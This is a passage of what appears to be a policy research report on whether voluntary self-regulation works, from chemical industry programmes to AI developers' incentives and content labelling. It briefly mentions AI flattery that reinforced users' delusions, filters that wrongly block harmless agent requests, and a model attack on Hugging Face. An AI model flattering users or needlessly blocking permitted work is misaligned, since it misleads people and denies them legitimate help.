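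Later studies disagreed. Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that participants cut emissions more than non-participants did. Innes and Sam (2008) discuss the objection that this effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time that affected all companies.

Vidovic and Khanna approached the selection problem by studying individual factories. The EPA credited a whole company even if only one of its factories took part, so a company earned no extra recognition when more of its factories signed up. Their sample contained 2,034 factories owned by 197 participating companies, but only 126 of the factories had made their own commitment. Between 1991 and 1995 those factories cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 46.3%, and the other 1,908 cut theirs by 42.8%.

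To find out whether the commitments caused this small difference, they estimated how likely each factory was to commit, using facts that should affect that decision but not later emissions, such as whether the EPA had invited the parent company in its first round. They then tested whether factories that were more likely to commit later polluted less, and found no significant link.

Vidovic and Khanna concluded that voluntary programmes without rewards or penalties are unlikely to work. Their result is weaker evidence about programmes that do offer a reward. Every company in the sample was already getting the publicity, so the study couldn't test whether publicity changed what the companies did. They found that an extra promise made little difference when it brought no extra credit, as we would expect if reputation were the motive.

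Bi and Khanna (2012) also used data on individual factories but included those whose parent companies had not joined the programme, and found that participation did reduce releases. According to *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*, participants were also 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. But the programme explains only part of the decline. In the EPA's full data, participating companies cut their releases by 41.8% and the others by 30.4%. Even if the programme caused that whole gap, participants would have made most of their reductions without it, unless it also led the other companies to cut theirs.

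### A shared label without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and a board member described the association's approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

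King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They measured how well known the companies were by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business.

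After Responsible Care began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, they found no significant effect. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this second test relied on little data. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

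The programme may still have improved the behaviour of companies outside it. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that outside observers may have turned their attention to companies without the label. They also warn that a shared label can shield heavy polluters from pressure to improve.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more thoroughly, using 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole. If local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed there. They compared plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants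 owned by non-members to estimate the effect of membership itself, and found that it raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution in the industry was falling by about 4% a year, so this is roughly four years of progress. The estimate would be biased if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, and they ran statistical checks for that kind of problem.

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which compares members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory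 pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join. That is questionable, because a company under such pressure might tighten its procedures generally.

If both results are right, members let routine pollution rise relative to other companies while preventing more accidents. Reputation could explain this, because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions appear only in a database. But accidents also destroy equipment and injure workers, so companies had good reason to prevent them even if the public never found out.

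### Adding outside audits

From 2005 the association required every member to have independent auditors certify its management systems. Because the requirement applied to existing members, researchers could compare the same plants before and after it, with other chemical plants as a control group. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants this way between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

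One possible reason is that the legal minimum had risen. Law and regulation covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft of the emissions study. By then, an auditor who confirmed that a member was following the codes was mostly confirming that it did what the law required.

Audits have a better record in studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Independent auditors check the companies that adopt it, but like Responsible Care, it doesn't limit how much a factory may emit. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. The programme promised more than the law required, but the benefit they found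 was that members met the legal minimum more reliably, not that they exceeded it.

In a second study, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash looked at more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard's monitoring and penalties are weak. Other researchers have found smaller or narrower benefits. For example, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) found benefits among large manufacturers of transport equipment.

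Selection is a likely reason that audits were associated with lower emissions under ISO 14001 but not under Responsible Care. The type of audit can't explain the difference, because the chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001. Companies that apply for ISO 14001 know that auditors will come, so the standard may attract those that already intend to improve. The chemical association, however, imposed audits on members that had joined when it didn't require them. Responsible Care is therefore the better test of how audits affect companies that didn't choose them, and the effect there was too small to detect.

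### Companies that pollute less than their permits allow

A factory can also exceed the legal minimum without joining a voluntary program. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied monthly records from 1990 to 2004 for 251 large American pulp and paper mills. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the oxygen-depleting waste and about 30% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. In a typical month, only about 1% of the mills broke a limit.

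The states imposed only 39 fines for these two pollutants in the whole period, averaging about $32,700. Yet in the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state discharged about 6% less oxygen-depleting waste and 8% less solids. The mills closest to their limits tended to respond most, but mills far below their limits also cut their discharges.

Selection is much less of a problem here, because a mill doesn't choose when the state fines another mill. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill with its own record at other times and allowed for seasons and trends. When they shuffled the fines at random among the mills, the effect disappeared.

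Waste treatment at the mills depends on living microbes and the weather, so discharges vary a lot. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed, so a mill that expects tougher enforcement wants a wider safety margin. This explanation relies on the regulator's reputation for punishing violations and doesn't require the mills to care about their own. The study explains why over-compliance rose and fell, but not why the mills stayed so far below their limits for years.

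Public opinion may partly explain why firms exceed the minimum. The book *Shades of Green* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2003) argued that a pulp mill faces legal, economic and social pressure, and needs a kind of "licence" from each source. A mill with a valid permit can still lose its social licence if its neighbours are angry about the smell. *An Integrated Theory of Corporate Environmental Compliance and Overcompliance* (Rorie, 2015) tested this framework by asking people how they would act in hypothetical business situations, and found mixed support. The factors that predicted breaking the rules differed from those that predicted exceeding them, so pressure that stops violations won't necessarily produce over-compliance.

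Surveys of companies give a similarly mixed picture of consumers' influence. In *Environmental Compliance*, Wu (2009) examined why some companies violate environmental standards and others exceed them. Wu found some evidence of strategic motives, such as influencing future regulation, but none that companies exceeded standards because of green consumers. Managers' own attitudes mattered more than Wu had expected. However, a companion paper based on a survey in Oregon, Wu and Wirkkala's *Firms' Motivations for Environmental Overcompliance* (2009), found that market forces played a part, along with regulation and managers' values. Consumers may have more influence on which companies join a publicised programme like 33/50 than on how much companies pollute.

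Some over-compliance can save a firm money even without improving its reputation. In one case from the Environmental Law Institute volume, the oil company Conoco spent $560,000 on equipment to capture vapour from 16 natural gas wells. The equipment saved $60,000 a year in gas. It also saved more than $2 million in compliance costs, because the wells became so clean that they no longer needed air pollution permits.

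### When did voluntary programmes work?

Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, thinks the most important condition for self-regulation is that members are penalized for breaking the rules. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he also recommends impartial checks, often by outsiders, and forums where members can revise the rules.

Industries have trouble penalizing their own members. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, and as of 2013 the chemical association had never expelled a member for neglecting Responsible Care. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could turn to a government regulator instead. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its findings on a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the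 commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But the nuclear industry also had few companies and little price competition, so we can't tell from its success how much the threat of punishment contributed.

The case for outside audits is weaker than King suggests. King credits the Responsible Care reforms with better environmental management among members, but the article cited for this appeared in 2005, the year mandatory certification began, so it can hardly reflect the audits. The later studies cover the audits and found no measurable improvement.

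The evidence is strongest for credible enforcement of the law, since the paper mills responded to fines on their neighbours even when they were already well within their permits. Enforcement is also the condition that a voluntary programme can't provide itself.

### What carries over to AI

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, required companies to have procedures but let them choose their own targets, as California's SB 53 does with safety frameworks. The industry's record gives reason to doubt that adopting such procedures is enough to reduce harm. Membership is also poor evidence of a good safety record, since companies with worse records have more to gain from a respected label.

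The research methods are much harder to apply to AI. A factory's emissions can be metered every month in pounds, and a chemist can say how toxic each pound is. No comparable unit exists for the risk that an AI model will help someone make a weapon or will escape control. Developers publish test results, but they often choose the tests themselves, and a model that passes may still be dangerous in a way nobody tested for.

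Counting disasters instead would take far too long. The chemical accident study implies that plants outside Responsible Care had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants each year, and estimating the programme's effect took data from almost 3,000 plants over 14 years. If the 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 had accidents at the same rate, they would have about five in a decade. A programme that prevented 15% of them would avert less than one, which nobody could distinguish from luck. The catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent should be much rarer than these chemical accidents.

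Researchers studying a small industry also lack a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a programme's effects are hard to identify in concentrated industries, because almost every company tends to join at about the same time. The Seoul commitments have this problem, because most of the leading developers signed them together.

Having few companies may help a voluntary programme work, even if it makes the results harder to measure. King and Lenox explain that a very large company like DuPont has so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it may benefit from protecting that reputation even when smaller companies contribute nothing. A leading AI developer could be in the same position. A dozen companies can also watch one another more easily than 1,500 can.

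Outsiders can measure the results of some AI safety duties, as they can with emissions. They can check whether a generated image carries a label, whether a developer published a report with a new model, and how many days a developer took to disclose an incident. If a state fined one developer for a late report, researchers could check whether others began to file earlier, which would resemble the effect that Shimshack and Ward found among paper mills.

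## Who rewards an AI developer for exceeding the minimum?

Staff, customers, investors and officials could all reward a developer for careful work. Their actions are better evidence of this than their survey answers, because people can praise safety in a survey without giving anything up. Much of the evidence about their actions concerns Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. So much else happened to the company that year that it is hard to isolate the effect of its safety work.

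### Job candidates and staff

Recruits might reward a developer by choosing to work there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice. Whenever such a recruit accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

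Suppose three researchers turn down job offers from one of Anthropic's competitors and join Anthropic instead. If the competitor assumes they wanted more money, it will probably raise its salaries. But if all three say they declined because it lets nobody outside the company test its models, it may decide that allowing outside testing is cheaper than the raises. Researchers can influence a developer this way only if good researchers are scarce and can find out about its practices before they join.

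Amodei has an interest in telling this story because it makes Anthropic look good to recruits, customers and regulators. The essay doesn't name the practices or the companies, and it gives no figures on how many recruits cited a practice. Recruits also have a reason to tell their new boss that they joined because of the company's principles and not the salary.

Independent figures support part of the account by showing that Anthropic attracts and keeps staff unusually well. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, put Anthropic's retention rate at 80% for people hired over the previous two years. Google DeepMind's rate was 78% and OpenAI's 67%, according to Fortune (2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire thought some of this was unsurprising, because Anthropic was the fashionable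 start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff to recruit from.

A later analysis by the data company Zeki covered 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles in 2025 for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind, it was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

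Fast growth alone can produce a high ratio of hires to departures. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose seven. If one grows by 152%, Anthropic's annual rate in Zeki's data, it has to hire 159 people, or about 23 for each departure. If the other grows by 27%, DeepMind's rate, it has to hire 34, or about five for each departure. The first company's ratio is more than four times the second's, even though researchers are equally likely to leave either company.

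Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why colleagues were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and stock in companies that hadn't yet gone public. None of these reasons concerns a competitor's safety record. Zeki's researchers also cited DeepMind's tighter publication rules, which reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products. Researchers who left over those rules may have wanted more openness, which has some connection to safety, or may just have wanted to publish.

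Neither SignalFire's figures nor Zeki's come from a controlled study. Researchers could measure how much candidates care about safety by showing them job offers with randomly varied pay and safety practices, or by following people who held similar offers from two developers.

Staff can also punish a developer that doesn't live up to its reputation. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The State of AI reported that some sceptics found the timing convenient and suspected a stunt. In November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. A developer known for safety probably attracts the people most likely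 to resign over safety, so a few public departures don't prove that it is less careful than its competitors, whose employees may have expected less.

### Business customers

Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers than about recruits, writing only that they "sometimes" have a similar effect. In the clearest example from 2026 of business customers responding to a safeguard, the safeguard made the product less attractive.

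As a safeguard, Anthropic retained data from Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. Keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers lets a developer check them for signs of misuse, such as preparations for a cyberattack. But a law firm may not want its confidential papers on another company's servers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists Fable's data retention as one reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though revenue still rose by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. He also mentions unpopular versions of another Anthropic model, a strong competing model from OpenAI, and claims of seasonally weak demand. The slowdown therefore can't be used to estimate how much revenue the retention policy cost Anthropic.

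Anthropic's response is more informative, because the company would have had little reason to change the policy if no important customer had minded it. In September it introduced automated monitoring that runs in customers' own cloud systems, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by late November business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic also found a way to keep looking for misuse without holding the data, so at least part of the commercial cost came from the safeguard's design rather than its purpose.

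Safeguards that block legitimate work disrupt customers' work more as they give models longer tasks. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Someone who asks one question will rarely notice, but an AI agent that makes 200 requests to finish a task will avoid being blocked only 13% of the time, if the errors are independent. A customer whose agent fails on about seven tasks out of eight will look for another supplier, even if it approves of the filter's purpose.

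Competitors can advertise that their systems are less restrictive. When xAI announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. This promise is evidence that xAI thought users wanted fewer restrictions, but we can't tell from it how many customers xAI gained by offering them.

### Consumers

Consumers reacted to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026 Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" because the proposed contract did too little to prevent mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract the next day. On 28 February OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT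 as the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, whereas a safety minimum covers what the developer has to do, such as testing a model or securing it against theft. Anthropic refused to supply its models for two purposes, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which it described as "high-level usage areas". It didn't offer to test its models more thoroughly. Its objection to autonomous weapons rested partly on safety, since it argued that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power them, but its objection to mass surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. People who switched to Claude may have opposed surveillance, the military or President Trump without having any view on how carefully either company tests its models.

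The market research firm Sensor Tower measured the reaction in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The table shows how much each US figure changed from the day before.

| Measure | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 27 February | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, 28 February | +51% | −13% |
| Daily users, 28 February | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, 1 March | +8% | −5% |

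Claude's daily downloads roughly doubled over the two days. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the first day and 25% on the second. On 28 February almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before, and one-star reviews of the app rose nearly ninefold.

Sensor Tower published no figures for cancelled subscriptions, which are different from uninstalls. It also didn't publish how many people uninstalled ChatGPT, so the increase in uninstalls may have involved only a small share of its users. ChatGPT's daily American audience was 2% smaller than a week earlier, and its worldwide audience grew by 3% on 2 March.

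The same number of users switching matters much more to a small company than to a large one. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If one in every 600 ChatGPT users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 10%, while ChatGPT's would have shrunk by less than 0.2%. A good reputation could therefore be worth a lot to a challenger even when bad publicity does little damage to the market leader.

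Claude was also rising in the American App Store before the dispute. It ranked 131st at the end of January and was in the top 20 for much of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). 9to5Mac reports that it entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign that criticised OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Most of the climb therefore came before Amodei's refusal. Estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, cited in ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*, put Claude's daily mobile users at about 5 million in early February and 11.3 million on 2 March, but that period includes the advertising campaign as well as the dispute.

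Uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped on the day OpenAI announced its deal, which the adverts can't easily explain. The jump is good evidence that consumers react to a highly publicised decision they dislike, but much weaker evidence that they would reward a safety practice described deep in a technical report. There was also no control group, and Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, too early to judge whether new users stayed.

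ChatGPT users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) rated its interface and how well it fitted into their work as more important reasons for adopting it than better output. Claude scored highest on technical tasks, although its lead over ChatGPT wasn't statistically significant, and it scored lower than ChatGPT on speed and interface. These are stated preferences, and the survey didn't test what people would pay for. An experiment could test this by offering the same chatbot at different prices and with different safety practices, but people spending imaginary money might be more generous than real subscribers.

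Consumers can also punish caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to get the old model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% of them expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it. Some accused OpenAI of paternalism, and one compared it to a "tyrant parent" taking away a child's plate. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that some users also wanted OpenAI to reverse changes to safety mechanisms and restrictions on the model's behaviour. In 5,463 posts, users demanded more control over which model they used.

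OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and promised a new version with more of the old model's personality. The people who posted were not a random sample of users, and many objected to losing a familiar product rather than to safety itself. But OpenAI changed course, so it evidently thought their complaints mattered.

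The same users don't always want fewer limits. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter people so much that many found it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Flattery can be dangerous when it reinforces a user's delusions, so users' complaints improved safety in this case. They could notice the flattery in an ordinary conversation, but almost none of them could detect that a model had become better at helping someone build a weapon.

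### Investors

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors bought the shares although they would have unusually little power over the company. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the company must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

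The offering's success suggests that investors will tolerate such commitments in a fast-growing company, but we can't tell whether the commitments raised or lowered the price. Three analyses published before the sale considered how safety or governance could cost shareholders money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public-benefit duty. PitchBook (2026) said uncertainty about the trust and the founders' control could delay the offering by 60 to 90 days if the prospectus didn't explain them clearly. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit earnings from its best models.

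An event study could measure the effect more directly. Researchers would estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then check whether they moved differently on the day it announced, say, a delay for extra safety tests. Estimating the normal pattern usually takes months of earlier prices, but by 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days and OpenAI hadn't gone public. Google and Microsoft have long price histories, but they earn money from so many products that a decision about one AI model may barely affect their shares.

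The prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so we shouldn't read them as boasts about safety or as forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks the document understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, the company may have expected expensive caution to impress investors less than it impresses recruits.

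Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the share price would react if Anthropic made safety decisions that hurt its profits, and that investors would then have reason to press the company. Those investors include Anthropic's 5,300 employees, who held an estimated $232 billion in shares at the time of the offering, so a long delay to a model could cost them a great deal. Tallarita warned that founders and employees could combine to override the trust in a dispute over safety. Amodei promised at the listing that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". No observed decision has yet tested either prediction.

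Going public gave outsiders more information about safety. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a safety policy threshold concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so the disclosure is better evidence that a legal duty can lead companies to disclose than that investors reward openness.

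### Officials

Officials can reward a developer by buying from it, regulating it more gently or adopting its ideas, but they can also punish it. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully and violated Anthropic's right to free speech, Nolan reports. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

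In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a broader warning that the company's stance on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The refusal lost Anthropic the federal government as a customer but at the same time attracted consumers, who were downloading Claude in record numbers. The dispute was about permitted uses, so it doesn't show that officials would punish a developer for testing its models more than the law requires.

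Later in 2026 the same administration moved closer to one of Anthropic's positions. In September Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its competitors did. The White House Accord, signed on 29 September, advocated similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei. A developer benefits when officials adopt a standard it already meets, as in Denicolò's model, where companies exceed a rule to show that others can afford to do the same. But the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's example persuaded the White House, and Amodei has an interest in suggesting that it did.

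Developers also can't count on leniency from officials in return for openness. California sued OpenAI in November over its models' attack on Hugging Face, NPR reported, even though the company had disclosed the attack when SB 53 didn't require it to. The state might have treated OpenAI more harshly if the company had stayed silent, but other developers deciding whether to volunteer bad news will see that disclosure didn't prevent a lawsuit.

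## Do developers go beyond the rules on labelling AI-generated content?

A label saying that AI made an image is one of the few safety measures customers can see, so a developer that wants to look responsible has good reason to go beyond the law on labelling. Several developers began marking their images and videos years before any law required it. But most people see those images on social media, where platforms often remove or ignore the marks.

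### How the marks work

Content credentials are signed data attached to an image, video or audio file that record its origin and later edits. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the format. For an AI-generated picture, it works like this:

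1. The image generator writes a record, called a manifest, which names the tool and states that AI made the picture. Editing software can add to the record later.
2. The generator calculates a hash of the picture and puts it in the manifest. A hash is a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel.
3. The developer's system signs the manifest with a secret key.
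4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to the developer.
5. The viewer's software calculates the hash again, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the certificate to check the signature.

If a forger alters the picture, the hash won't match, and a forger who writes a false manifest can't sign it with the developer's key. But a forger can delete the manifest. Most pictures online have no credentials, so viewers can't conclude anything from a missing manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that valid credentials don't prove a picture is truthful either. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged event.

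An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can find. It holds much less information than a manifest, and outsiders can check for it only if the company that controls the detector lets them. In October 2025, OpenAI still didn't let outsiders use its detector for videos from Sora, its video generator. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report in *Drowning in AI Slop* that by September 2026 Google and OpenAI both offered public checkers, although OpenAI's worked only on images. By then, images from OpenAI and the video company Runway also carried SynthID.

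Credentials are easier to lose than watermarks. They are metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy them. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that cropping a file or just saving it to a laptop could also remove them. Bengio and colleagues warned in November 2025 that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade both credentials and watermarks.

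| What someone does with the picture | Content credentials | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the metadata | Lost | Unaffected |
| Takes a screenshot | Lost | Can survive |
| Crops or edits it | Often lost | Can survive, but heavy editing may destroy it |
| Uploads it to a social media platform | Usually lost | Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still find their signals in September 2026 |

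Developers can combine the methods. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, explain that if a manifest is lost, a checker can find a stored copy using either a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the picture and kept in a database.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and China all have labelling laws, but the laws bind different companies.

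| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate content | Mark all output so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes | Tell viewers that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
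| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025 | Developers of tools with more than a million monthly users | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one, and provide a free checker | 2 August 2026 |
| The same Act | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Developers and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels; platforms must also check what users post | September 2025 |

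The later European date comes from the 2026 AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Reed Smith, another law firm, says the extension applies only to the marking duty. The extension ran until 2 December, so no audit has yet tested the older image generators after they had to comply.

Article 50 doesn't require social media platforms to label what their users post. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public safety. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't make them compulsory. Guidance from the European Commission recommends them more firmly. A platform that labels deepfakes is therefore doing more than the law strictly requires, though perhaps no more than its regulator expects.

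In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code for companies that have to comply with Article 50. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds nothing to the Act's duties, and it separates the measures the Act requires from optional ones. Its 190 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signing makes enforcement more predictable, because the Commission plans to check signatories mainly against the code. Meta refused to sign the EU's earlier code for general-purpose models, but it may have signed this one for that practical benefit rather than because of a change of heart. A signature would be stronger evidence of going beyond the rules if it came from a company that Article 50 doesn't bind. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency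 Code of Practice, Explained* notes that developers who only supply models to others may sign too.

A developer cannot easily exceed the marking duty by using better technology. The Act requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", so the legal minimum rises as the technology improves. A developer that uses both credentials and a watermark may only be doing what the Act requires.

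### Which developers marked their output early?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 popular image generators in 2025, when Article 50 was law but didn't yet apply. They made at least two images with each, inspected the metadata and ran publicly available detectors. Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own product did so. Twelve generators used metadata, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight generators used an invisible watermark, and one of them, Google's Gemini, also used metadata.

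The second team shares several members with the first and examined files from ten tools in September 2026. Comparing the two studies shows which companies changed.

| Developer | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | C2PA credentials | C2PA credentials |
| OpenAI | C2PA credentials | C2PA credentials; SynthID and a signal of its own on images |
| Runway | C2PA credentials | C2PA credentials and SynthID |
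| Google | SynthID and plain metadata | C2PA credentials and SynthID |
| xAI | Plain metadata | C2PA credentials |
| Meta | Not tested | Plain metadata |

Adobe, OpenAI, Runway, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and the French company Mistral's chatbot were using credentials at least a year before the law applied to them. Google relied on its own watermark first, but both Google and xAI had added C2PA credentials to these products by the European deadline. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark. OpenAI later added credentials, which the second team found in a video it made through OpenAI's developer site.

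Most of this marking is early compliance. It exceeded the law when these companies began, but it no longer does where Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so companies had two years to prepare, and building the marks into new products was probably easier than adding them at the deadline. Even in late 2023, marking didn't exceed every minimum for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, because their White House pledge already covered identifying AI-generated images and audio.

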